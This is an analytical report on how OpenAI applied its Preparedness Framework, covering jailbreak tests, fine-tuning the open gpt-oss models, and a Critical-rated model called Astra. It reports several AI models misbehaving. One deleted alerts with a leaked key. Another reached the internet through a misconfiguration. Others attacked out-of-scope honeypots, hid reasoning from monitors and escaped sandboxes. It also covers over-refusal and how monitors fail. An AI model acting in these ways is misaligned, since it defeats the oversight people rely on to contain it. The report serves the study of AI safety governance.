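- On a platform run by Gray Swan, a security company, 277 of 28,367 attempts succeeded against the model itself. OpenAI checked 60 and found that the monitor would have stopped 58. It put the other two down to grading errors.
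- The UK AI Security Institute found one jailbreak that evaded every layer. OpenAI was still patching it when it published the system card.

The last finding suggests that patching the earlier attacks had not stopped all attacks of that kind. OpenAI accepted that users might discover others after release. It argued for release on the grounds that such attacks are hard to find, people who look for them risk a ban, and the company would learn of published ones quickly. To test whether it would catch people looking for attacks, it ran two days of its testers' traffic through its enforcement system. The system flagged every active tester for review, and staff banned them. But the testers spent whole days asking about weapons, which made them easier to notice than one patient attacker would be.

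OpenAI also tried to measure the effect on novices. It gave contractors with scientific backgrounds outside biology two one-hour quizzes, one with a search engine and one with the protected version of ChatGPT agent. On questions about abrin, a plant poison, the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On anthrax, it was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it. OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect, so it may have missed a modest one. The quizzes also lasted only an hour each, while the threat model assumes weeks or months, and they didn't involve laboratory work. The result is some evidence that the safeguards worked, but the study didn't test how much an unprotected model would help a novice.

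### What a precautionary rating means

When OpenAI rates a model High as a precaution, it applies the same safeguards and security controls as it would if the model had crossed the threshold. An ordinary High rating would mean that OpenAI believed the model could meaningfully help a novice make a known weapon, while a precautionary one means that OpenAI can't confidently rule that out or, with GPT-5, that it wants its protections in place before the question becomes urgent.

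The argument for acting early is strong. Proof that a model helps novices would have to come from a long laboratory study or an attack, while unnecessary safeguards mostly cost money and annoy users. Acting early also let OpenAI test its defences on models that were probably not dangerous enough for every mistake to cause harm.

One drawback is over-refusal. More than a third of what the reasoning monitor flagged on its hard test set was harmless, and OpenAI said it had accepted this in order to catch more dangerous content. In 25 of the 179 conversations that the biologists submitted while attacking ChatGPT agent, the model had been needlessly cautious about safe biology. A vaccine researcher would face this problem every day until they were admitted to the trusted-access programme. With GPT-5, OpenAI tried to reduce over-refusal through "safe completions", a training method that rewards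 the most helpful answer the safety rules allow, rather than a simple choice between complying and refusing.

The label also becomes harder to interpret. Fortune (2025) reported that the High rating meant ChatGPT agent could give novices meaningful help in making biological threats. That is the definition of High, but OpenAI did not claim it about this model. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* quoted OpenAI's caveat. A later model that does cross the threshold will get the same rating, and version 2 does not require OpenAI to announce the difference.

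### The laboratory trial

Better evidence about novices came in 2026, when Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They ran a randomised trial with 153 novices between June and August 2025. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. Both attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic material.

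Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the workflow, against 6.6% of the internet group, or four or five people in each. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, and even that gap narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have lowered the success rate by a quarter or more than doubled it.

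The trial supports OpenAI's statement that it had no definitive evidence in mid-2025. It also shows that written tests reveal little about laboratory work, since models that outscored experts on virology questions barely helped beginners complete the laboratory tasks. But so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed an important effect. A 1.4-fold improvement would be serious if one novice in a hundred could succeed without a model, but trivial if only one in a million could. Version 2 doesn't define how much help is "meaningful", so even a precise result might not settle the rating. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which OpenAI's later ones have far surpassed.

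### The first High in cybersecurity

OpenAI approached its cyber threshold more gradually. It described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, as very capable but not High, and wrote that models would probably cross the threshold in the near future. It reached the same conclusion about its next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company could not rule out High for GPT-5.3-Codex because that model was the first to pass all three of its "canary" thresholds.

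OpenAI chose the three tests after studying past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm. All of those incidents had required skill at finding advanced exploits, the ability to automate a whole attack, and enough consistency to work at scale or avoid detection.

| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding exploits | Professional capture-the-flag challenges | About the same | About the same |
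| Consistency | CVE-Bench: real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Whole attacks | Cyber Range: 15 simulated networks | 53% | 80% |

The model's Cyber Range result was a marked improvement, with 12 of the 15 networks solved. It had 16 tries at each and passed if it succeeded once. In one, it had to notice that a server was running modified software, find a copy, reverse-engineer it and break in, without the hints that earlier models had needed. It also found solutions that OpenAI hadn't intended. In one exercise it set off too many alarms, found a key in a log, used it to delete the alerts, and captured the flag. After OpenAI fixed the leak, the model kept trying similar tricks, without success.

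The consistency result is much less decisive. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, which it measures with CVE-Bench. If that was the test it failed, the pass mark was between 87% and 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap between the two models is about three attempts out of 102. OpenAI treats passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. None of the tests involves a well-defended network with people watching for intruders.

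Outside results were mixed too. In tests by Irregular, a security company, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of simulated network attacks, up from 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex but below the 100% scored by GPT-5.2 Thinking. It scored slightly below both older models on exploiting flaws, and solved none of a separate set of challenges that require planning a multi-stage operation under realistic constraints. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used the model to find new flaws in real software.

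Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman announced the model as the first that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". OpenAI was less definite in the system card, where it said only that it was treating the model as High.

### Weaker protection by design

The safeguards have the same layers as in biology, but here OpenAI aimed only to "impede and disrupt" attackers while keeping the same abilities easily available to defenders, who also need to find flaws and write exploits. The model therefore helps with most dual-use requests and refuses clearly harmful ones, such as stealing passwords. Logged-in users can use its advanced abilities by default, but those who often make high-risk requests have to verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, explains that classifiers send suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2.

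The monitor performed worse than the biological one. On hard examples, it caught 77.8% of risky prompts and 88.8% of risky answers, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were risky. OpenAI acknowledged that so many false alarms could delay the discovery of a real attacker.

Testers also got past it, finding six complete universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours, an average of one every 229 hours, and 14 partial ones. A second group reported 132 confirmed cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. The UK AI Security Institute built a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. Given up to 200 tries, it succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests.

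OpenAI concluded that the monitor still needed hardening, but that these failures shouldn't block the release. It stressed how much effort the attacks had taken, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's ten hours. Its better argument is that the testers attacked only one layer of protection. A real user who made 200 attempts at a forbidden request would probably get enough warnings to lose the account. That depends on OpenAI linking the attempts to one person, and it listed weak identity checks and banned users returning under new names among the remaining risks. Critics later disputed whether OpenAI also had to protect against misalignment inside the company.

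### High becomes the normal rating

Once OpenAI had rated GPT-5 High for biology, it kept the rating for the rest of the series. It didn't make a new case for rating GPT-5.3-Codex High, although the model still scored below the median scientist on the faulty procedures and about the same as its predecessors on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI had also begun counting refusals as correct answers when judging whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that refusing couldn't make a model appear less capable. The change affected GPT-5.2 Thinking, which refused or gave only a guarded answer to 30% of the questions on practical know-how.

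The same happened in cybersecurity, but faster. In March 2026 GPT-5.4 Thinking became the first general-purpose model for which OpenAI put High cyber safeguards in place, a month after it did so for the specialised coding model. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna in August, it treated both as High in biology and cybersecurity. The same update gave people on ChatGPT's free plan a new default model. The High rating, which OpenAI had first applied to a single agent just over a year earlier, now covered the models behind ChatGPT.

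## How was the framework applied to the open-weight gpt-oss models?

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Anyone can download, change and run them without OpenAI's involvement. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model was still below the framework's High threshold in both areas.

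### Why published weights are a special case

When a model runs on OpenAI's servers, the company can watch how people use it, ban accounts, fix a newly discovered jailbreak or withdraw the model. It can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights. The smaller gpt-oss model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on a good home computer, with no account and no record for anyone to review. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that attackers could retrain the models to get past their refusals or to be better at causing harm, and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access.

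Most of the safeguards in version 2 don't work for open-weight models, because retraining can remove the refusals, OpenAI's staff can't see the conversations, and anyone can get the model. Version 2 also requires strong security for a model rated High, partly to prevent theft of the weights, which makes little sense if OpenAI publishes them.

OpenAI also couldn't recall gpt-oss if it later discovered that the models could do more than the tests had shown, though it could protect its next model better.

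### How version 2 covers open weights

Under version 2, OpenAI's tests of any model whose weights it plans to publish should include fine-tuning, and publishing an existing model's weights counts as a change that can require a new assessment. If OpenAI decided to publish o3's weights, for example, it would need a new assessment wherever the old one relied on monitoring.

The gpt-oss models were new, so OpenAI began with its usual automated tests. gpt-oss-120b, as released, scored below the warning level in all three Tracked Categories. The Safety Advisory Group could have stopped there for a model that OpenAI hosts itself, but for gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI also asked whether an attacker could retrain the model until it reached High, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

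### The worst-case study

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported the retraining experiments in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the resources to build such a model from scratch. This attacker is far more capable than the novice in version 2's definition of High. But skilled people can share their work, and novices could already download "uncensored" copies of many open models.

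The researchers first made a version that almost never refused, and its scores on general science questions stayed about the same. They then trained the model further to do as well as possible in biology or hacking. They left out self-improvement because the model was far below the High threshold and they didn't expect more training of this kind to change that.

They compared the results with o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The biology tests were largely the ones OpenAI used for its other models:

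| Biology test | Human yardstick | Retrained gpt-oss-120b | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on the five stages of making a weapon | 20% | Above it | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% for a scientist at the 80th percentile, 80% for the consensus | Between the two | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| 108 faulty published procedures | 42% for the median scientist, 54% for the consensus | Below both | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
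| TroubleshootingBench (faulty unpublished procedures) | 36.4% for a scientist at the 80th percentile | Below it | Clearly better than all three |

Wallace and colleagues found that the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on practical know-how and lower on the other three tests. SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the retrained model scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. Giving the model more computing power to answer each question didn't raise its scores.

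OpenAI had also reduced the amount of biology in the model's training data, cutting several datasets by about half. Attackers can't undo this safeguard as easily as they can remove the model's refusals, but it seemed to have little effect. The model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similarly capable OpenAI model trained without the cut. Wallace and colleagues found this somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that attackers wouldn't gain much by putting the data back.

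Retraining had less effect in cybersecurity. On professional capture-the-flag challenges, the retrained model improved slightly, by less than the margin of error, and finished three points behind o3. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues reported some success with hints, while OpenAI reported none in the model card, which was based on a slightly later version of gpt-oss. The model failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon, and less because it lacked hacking knowledge.

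The researchers also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but they would probably alert the owner of a live system.

Wallace and colleagues gave several reasons they might have underestimated the model. Their training data was small and included no real examples of previously unknown software flaws, and their tools were fairly basic. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier. They left the final judgement to the framework's process.

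### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI showed a draft of the study to METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied AI agents that exploit software flaws. The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent. It added training material on finding errors in laboratory procedures, created TroubleshootingBench, a test whose answers models couldn't look up, updated an old virology test, and separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability.

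It turned down three urgent requests:

- **Use a stronger set-up in every test**, in which the model makes several attempts and keeps the best. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little more from the rest.
- **Stop using the 108 faulty procedures to set thresholds**, because they cover the real risk imperfectly. OpenAI replied that they gave a safety signal no other test provided.
- **Estimate what an attacker could do with open and closed models together**, using the open one whenever the closed one refused. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its harmless-looking test questions, so the results would reveal little about real weapons work.

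OpenAI's last reply is a reasonable comment on the tests, but it does not answer the reviewers' question. A terrorist could use a stronger closed model for the innocent-looking parts of a project and gpt-oss for the rest.

In its own account, published in October, METR (2025) said OpenAI had implemented eight of METR's 17 recommendations, although OpenAI said nine. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI hadn't published clear criteria for rating a model High, such as which expert scores the model would have to beat. When METR raised this again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but didn't share them or explain how it had set them.

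The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, and didn't ask METR whether it should release the weights. The study's assumptions excluded some plausible routes to harm, such as a biotech start-up retraining the model at great expense for legitimate research and then publishing the result. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI approved its post before publication. METR said this hadn't changed its conclusions, although OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study.

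### Below High, by what standard?

The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the experiments and concluded that gpt-oss-120b "did not reach High capability" in biology or cybersecurity, even after retraining with OpenAI's best methods. The cybersecurity conclusion seems sound, since the model couldn't get through any of the simulated networks.

The biology part is harder to assess. OpenAI's researchers argued that the retrained model was generally no better than o3, and that o3 was below High. But METR described o3 as close to the threshold. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but the set of 108 faulty procedures. ChatGPT agent also fell short of the experts on those procedures, yet OpenAI had treated it as High less than three weeks before publishing gpt-oss. Two days after publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as High, and GPT-5 was about as good as o3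 in biology.

Even if those ratings were precautionary, precaution matters more when a company can't undo a release. OpenAI's published conclusion is only that gpt-oss didn't reach High, and it didn't explain why the more cautious standard shouldn't apply there too.

A High rating also had very different consequences for the two releases. OpenAI had safeguards ready for ChatGPT agent, so it could rate the agent High and release it the same day. A High rating for gpt-oss would probably have stopped the release. There is no evidence that this difference influenced the group, but it is a reason to publish the thresholds before testing begins.

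Later evidence gives OpenAI's conclusion some support. In the 2026 laboratory trial, AI models from mid-2025 gave novices little or no measurable help with the full sequence of tasks. gpt-oss also can't interpret images, which makes it less useful for troubleshooting lab work.

### The comparison with other open models

OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss added little to the open models people could already download. It found that on most biology tests, at least one other open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The comparison was conservative in one respect, because OpenAI retrained only its own model, and an attacker could retrain the others too.

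But OpenAI's answer might have been less clear if it had finished testing earlier. It at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better than that model. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the tests, and OpenAI wrote that they were advanced enough that gpt-oss was not a significant step forward.

On one test, TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss was clearly ahead of the other open models. The test measures the ability to find mistakes in real laboratory work, which OpenAI had identified as the skill in which its model was furthest behind human experts. A small lead there could help a novice more than a large lead in textbook knowledge.

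The comparison can also justify a long series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, until an open model reaches High capability. Wallace and colleagues warned of this themselves and recommended that developers also consider absolute risk.

Under version 2, OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss was below High was enough to permit the release. A model below High needs no special safeguards, and the framework didn't require OpenAI to compare it with other open models. OpenAI introduced that comparison as a question worth asking "even without reaching High capability". Wallace and colleagues wrote that they gave such comparisons more weight than in earlier releases because OpenAI can do little after publishing the weights. The framework would still have allowed the release if gpt-oss had been below High but far ahead of every other open model, though OpenAI didn't say whether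 it would have released the model in that case.

### If an open model reached High

The rules for High models don't mention open weights, so they don't explicitly ban publishing them. To publish the weights, OpenAI would have to show that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm even if attackers could remove the refusals and nobody was monitoring. It is hard to see how a Safeguards Report could show this with the methods available in 2025. On an ordinary reading, OpenAI would therefore have to keep the weights private and offer the model only through its own services.

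The comparison with other companies' models could then be decisive. The Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from those models, so it might conclude that a High open model adds little risk beyond those that people can already download. The marginal-risk clause would be harder to use, because OpenAI would have to show that it was more protective than the rival company, and refusals that anyone can remove are weak evidence of that.

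Wallace and colleagues expected the problem to arise even with small open models if progress continued. They called for new methods, such as ways to stop people from retraining a model for particular tasks, and for investment in society's defences against biological and cyber threats. Six months after every model in the study failed on all five simulated networks, OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.3-Codex solved most of a newer set.

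OpenAI has since published gpt-oss-safeguard, an adaptation of gpt-oss that developers can use to label content according to their own written policies. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, it derives from a tool OpenAI uses internally, and specialised classifiers trained on large datasets can still outperform it. Under version 2, a model adapted from one below High ordinarily needs no further safety measures, so this release was a much easier decision than the original. None of the releases OpenAI listed between 22 September and 4 November 2026, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, was an open-weight model.

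## What did OpenAI do when a model reached the Critical level?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first Critical model, on 3 September 2026. Twenty-seven days earlier, it had first said that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for cybersecurity. In between, it paused some training, tightened security in its research systems and promised to rewrite the Preparedness Framework. It did not stop all work on Astra, and it released the model before publishing a new framework.

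| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out Critical, and paused Astra work that didn't meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and promised a rewrite |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had put on hold |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
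| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra, with limits on its advanced cyber abilities |
| 20 September | Stopped training and testing its most capable models, for 11 days |
| 5 November | Released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical |
| 18 November | Described a safety review between each stage of a model's development |

### What version 2 required

In version 2, OpenAI committed to "halt further development" of any model that reached the Critical level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The halt ends once OpenAI has specified these measures, even if it has not implemented them, though a separate rule requires sufficient safeguards during development. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before it had such a model.

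OpenAI didn't say whether the halt starts when it suspects a model is Critical or only when it formally decides that it is. It also didn't say whether "further development" includes the model's successors. It didn't promise to publish the standard, and the appendix on safeguards covers only High models.

### The first pause

OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, and announced it the next day. It said it was restricting the network access and tools of its more capable models, strengthening the protection of their weights, and pausing any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new controls. Monitors would check the model's reasoning whenever it worked as an agent, including in training, and alert security staff to risky actions.

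Axios reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. This account treats the halt and the separate rule on safeguards during development as the same thing.

Before the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents and its largest training runs, but not every run in which a model used tools. By 18 August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also required stronger isolation for anything that ran code written by a model. It monitored all use of Astra with tools.

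The monitoring system's detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Even if OpenAI meets both targets, an agent could keep working for about an hour after the system first flagged a problem.

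The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. OpenAI later explained in *Path to Astra* that it had paused this work, including "certain training for Astra", to harden its training systems after the Hugging Face incident. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. A significant number of other projects were also waiting to move to more secure systems, but some Astra training continued because it already met the new requirements.

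Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns. It also reported that OpenAI had determined Astra was Critical, but this was premature, since on 18 August OpenAI still said the model "may meet" the threshold.

### Why OpenAI decided to rewrite the framework

In its 18 August post, OpenAI wrote that progress on its upcoming models called for an approach that would build on the framework and go beyond it. The new version would bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it first set out in 2023, and that it wasn't responding only to the Hugging Face breach.

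Version 2 largely works by assessing what a model can do and matching the protections to the result. This fails if the company underestimates the model. Constantin reported that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Monitoring every sufficiently capable model that uses tools makes this kind of mistake less harmful, because the protection no longer depends on a correct rating in each risk area.

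Version 2's other weakness is its focus on release. It covers some internal agents, but most of its detailed procedures, including the Safeguards Report, deal with planned deployments. By August, OpenAI was mainly concerned about what models might do during training and testing, before they had any users.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI based the Critical rating on automated tests and expert assessments. On 7 August it had also promised to test the model with government agencies and AI safety organisations, but *Path to Astra* gives no results from them.

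On ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs websites' code in the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which OpenAI began disclosing to the software's maintainers.

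Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. The browser attack escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. The operating system attack started from an ordinary account and gained full control.

These results are strong evidence that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in difficult targets, but weaker evidence that it could do so in "many" critical systems, as the Critical threshold requires. The published examples cover only browser software and one operating system. OpenAI also didn't say how much the experts guided the model, although the threshold requires it to work without human intervention. And it gave no clear example of the other way to meet the threshold, which is planning a new kind of attack from a general goal.

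These doubts all suggest that OpenAI may have rated Astra too high, which is safer than rating it too low. A Critical rating brings extra costs and delays, so the company has a reason not to give one lightly. The label might attract security customers, but that seems a weak reason to accept weeks of disruption.

### What OpenAI treated as a Critical standard

The closest thing to a published Critical standard is a section of *Path to Astra* titled "Safeguards required for critical capabilities". It requires OpenAI's safeguards to "robustly prevent" malicious users from exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems or carrying out entire attacks on well-protected targets. Both during development and after release, OpenAI must also hold the model to "a very high standard for alignment" and be able to quickly detect and contain harmful actions if the model misbehaves anyway.

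These are goals without criteria for judging whether they have been met. The misuse requirement, that users must not be able to get from Astra the abilities that made it Critical, largely restates the Critical definition. OpenAI described its security measures for research in more detail in the 18 August post, but left out the test results and deadlines that would show whether they were working.

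The safeguards themselves are easier to identify:

| Danger | Safeguard | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Training Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests | Refused 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Misuse | Stricter refusals and broader monitoring for accounts judged to be higher risk | No figure |
| Misuse | Advanced cyber work limited at first to a small group of testers | Wider access to follow through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders |
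| Misalignment | Training Astra to stay within its authorised scope | No attempts to attack forbidden targets in a simulated test, against 56% of tests for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Misalignment | Monitoring all use with tools, and stopping suspicious activity automatically | Some evasion when testers told Astra to avoid detection |
| Misalignment and theft | Stricter isolation, encrypted copies of the model, and an alignment test before internal use | No figure |

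Astra's refusals improved greatly, but about one in twelve requests still got past them in the jailbreak tests. OpenAI relies on its other layers to stop these requests, and *Path to Astra* doesn't report how many got past every layer.

For the scope test, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the exercise involved in the Hugging Face incident and added "honeypots", decoy targets that a model had no permission to attack but might attack if it couldn't solve its task. GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to attack them, while Astra never did and still solved some of the tasks legitimately. OpenAI ran both models without their cyber safeguards, so the result reflects the models' own behavior.

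OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers asked it to perform certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign of coded messages in Astra's reasoning, and inferred that the evasion might be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

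OpenAI says alignment is the main protection and monitoring is an additional layer. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But if the monitors relied on the model's reasoning to raise those flags, some of the improvement could be because Astra revealed less in its reasoning.

OpenAI later said it focused the first shared capability limit it proposed for the industry on monitoring partly because monitoring was getting harder, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

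### The September pause

On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI was training used a network misconfiguration to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the company's later account. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian report, adds that the model had contacted an outside chatbot and that OpenAI credited a monitor with catching it. Training resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet.

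The incident exposed a gap in the controls that OpenAI had introduced in August, when it said that one compromised workload should not be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August because the new requirements were in place. Just over three weeks later, a single mistake in the network settings let a model reach the internet. The monitoring did work, which supports the company's argument for several layers of controls.

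OpenAI also reacted more strongly than in August, when it had paused some projects and let others continue if they met the new controls. In September it stopped training and evaluation across its most capable models. InfoCom reported that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its new frontier models by six weeks, independently of any security incident.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

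On 18 November OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. If the model was Critical like its predecessor, version 2 of the framework would have barred its release until the safeguards were sufficient. But OpenAI's phrase "our safety standards" could also refer to its newer internal rules, so it's unclear whether the framework or those rules kept the model back.

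### Safety cases and staged reviews

The Insider reported that OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for any research job in which a model acts as an agent. Staff have to explain why that particular job is safe to run. Under version 2, OpenAI instead starts with the model, asking whether it has crossed a threshold and then what protections it needs.

For example, suppose OpenAI wants to train a successor to Astra on long coding tasks. Staff might argue that the model can't reach the internet, that monitors would catch it if it did, and that staff could stop it before it did serious harm. They would need evidence for each step, such as the results of a recent attempt to break out of the sandbox and data on how often the monitors catch a model that is trying to hide. After September, a careful reviewer would also want proof that someone had checked the network settings. If the evidence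 for one step was weak, reviewers could see how much the argument depended on it.

The safety case's reliability depends on the people who review it and the tests behind it. OpenAI's staff write it, and one written for a run in August could have cited network controls that later failed. Still, writing a safety case before each job gives the company more chances to find a mistake than a single review before release.

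OpenAI's November account of its staged reviews describes the protections at each stage. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and inside several layers of isolation. Teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, escape their restrictions or communicate with agents they are supposed to be isolated from. Once employees start using a model for everyday work, it may have access to the wider internet, Slack and the company's code, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and live monitoring.

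OpenAI has also built Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, IT之家 reported. It works through the systems that run the models, so research teams don't each need their own off switch. The 35 seconds start only once a person or a monitor decides to intervene, and noticing and understanding the problem could take much longer.

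### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November OpenAI released its second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes it as a version of Astra trained to find flaws, test how attackers could exploit them and help fix them. The model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a remote target. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, scored 32.1%.

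OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its developer, classified as high severity. According to CNA, the model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* cautioned that there had been little independent verification. The Firefox results have the best outside support because Mozilla classified the flaws itself and has released fixes for many of them. The benchmark scores come only from OpenAI.

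Security specialists need this model to do much of what Astra refuses, so OpenAI relies more on controlling who can use it. At first, only selected customers of Daybreak Red, OpenAI's access tier for advanced and authorised security work, could use it. By default, API requests must come from approved networks. OpenAI also monitors whether the model goes beyond what the user has permission to do, and restricts requests that could severely damage essential services.

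Without safety instructions, the older GPT-5.6 Cyber overstepped its limits in 5.51% of graded runs, while GPT-6 Cyber did so in only 0.07%. This is a large improvement, but a million such runs of GPT-6 Cyber would still include about 700 violations. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber never went out of bounds in the graded runs.

OpenAI also used GPT-6 Cyber to attack its own systems. In controlled tests, agents using it and other OpenAI models broke out of isolated virtual machines and ran code on the host computers. The company used the findings to patch software and tighten its network restrictions. OpenAI uses the same kind of isolation to contain its models, so the tests help explain why it no longer relies on sandboxing alone.

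### Did OpenAI follow its own rules?

OpenAI's four posts on Astra between 7 August and 3 September don't mention the halt rule, so its position on the rule has to be inferred from its actions. In *Path to Astra*, the company wrote that a Critical model "requires stronger safeguards during development and before release", which is accurate but incomplete.

#### Did it halt development?

OpenAI halted only part of Astra's training. Some continued throughout August, and the large run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra.

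OpenAI's conduct is easiest to defend if the halt begins only when it formally designates a model as Critical. By 1 September it believed that its safeguards were sufficient, so it could argue that it had already specified the standard and had no reason to halt. But under this reading OpenAI could always avoid the halt, because it chooses when to make the designation. It could keep developing a model that it suspected was Critical and announce the rating only after finishing the safeguards.

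On a stricter reading, the halt should have started on 7 August. OpenAI's practice supports this reading, because when it couldn't rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, it applied the High safeguards straight away. If it had treated Astra the same way at Critical, it would have stopped all development until it had specified the standard. Fortune also summarised the framework as having committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the threshold, which is closer to a full halt than to what happened. Mowshowitz went further in 2025, arguing that any pause has to come before a model becomes Critical.

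The stricter reading seems better, because a rule meant to prevent danger is of little use if it takes effect only after the company has finished preparing. But OpenAI did more than the lenient reading required, slowing its work weeks before the designation at considerable cost. The fullest halt came in late September, in response to an incident rather than a rating.

#### Did it specify the standard first?

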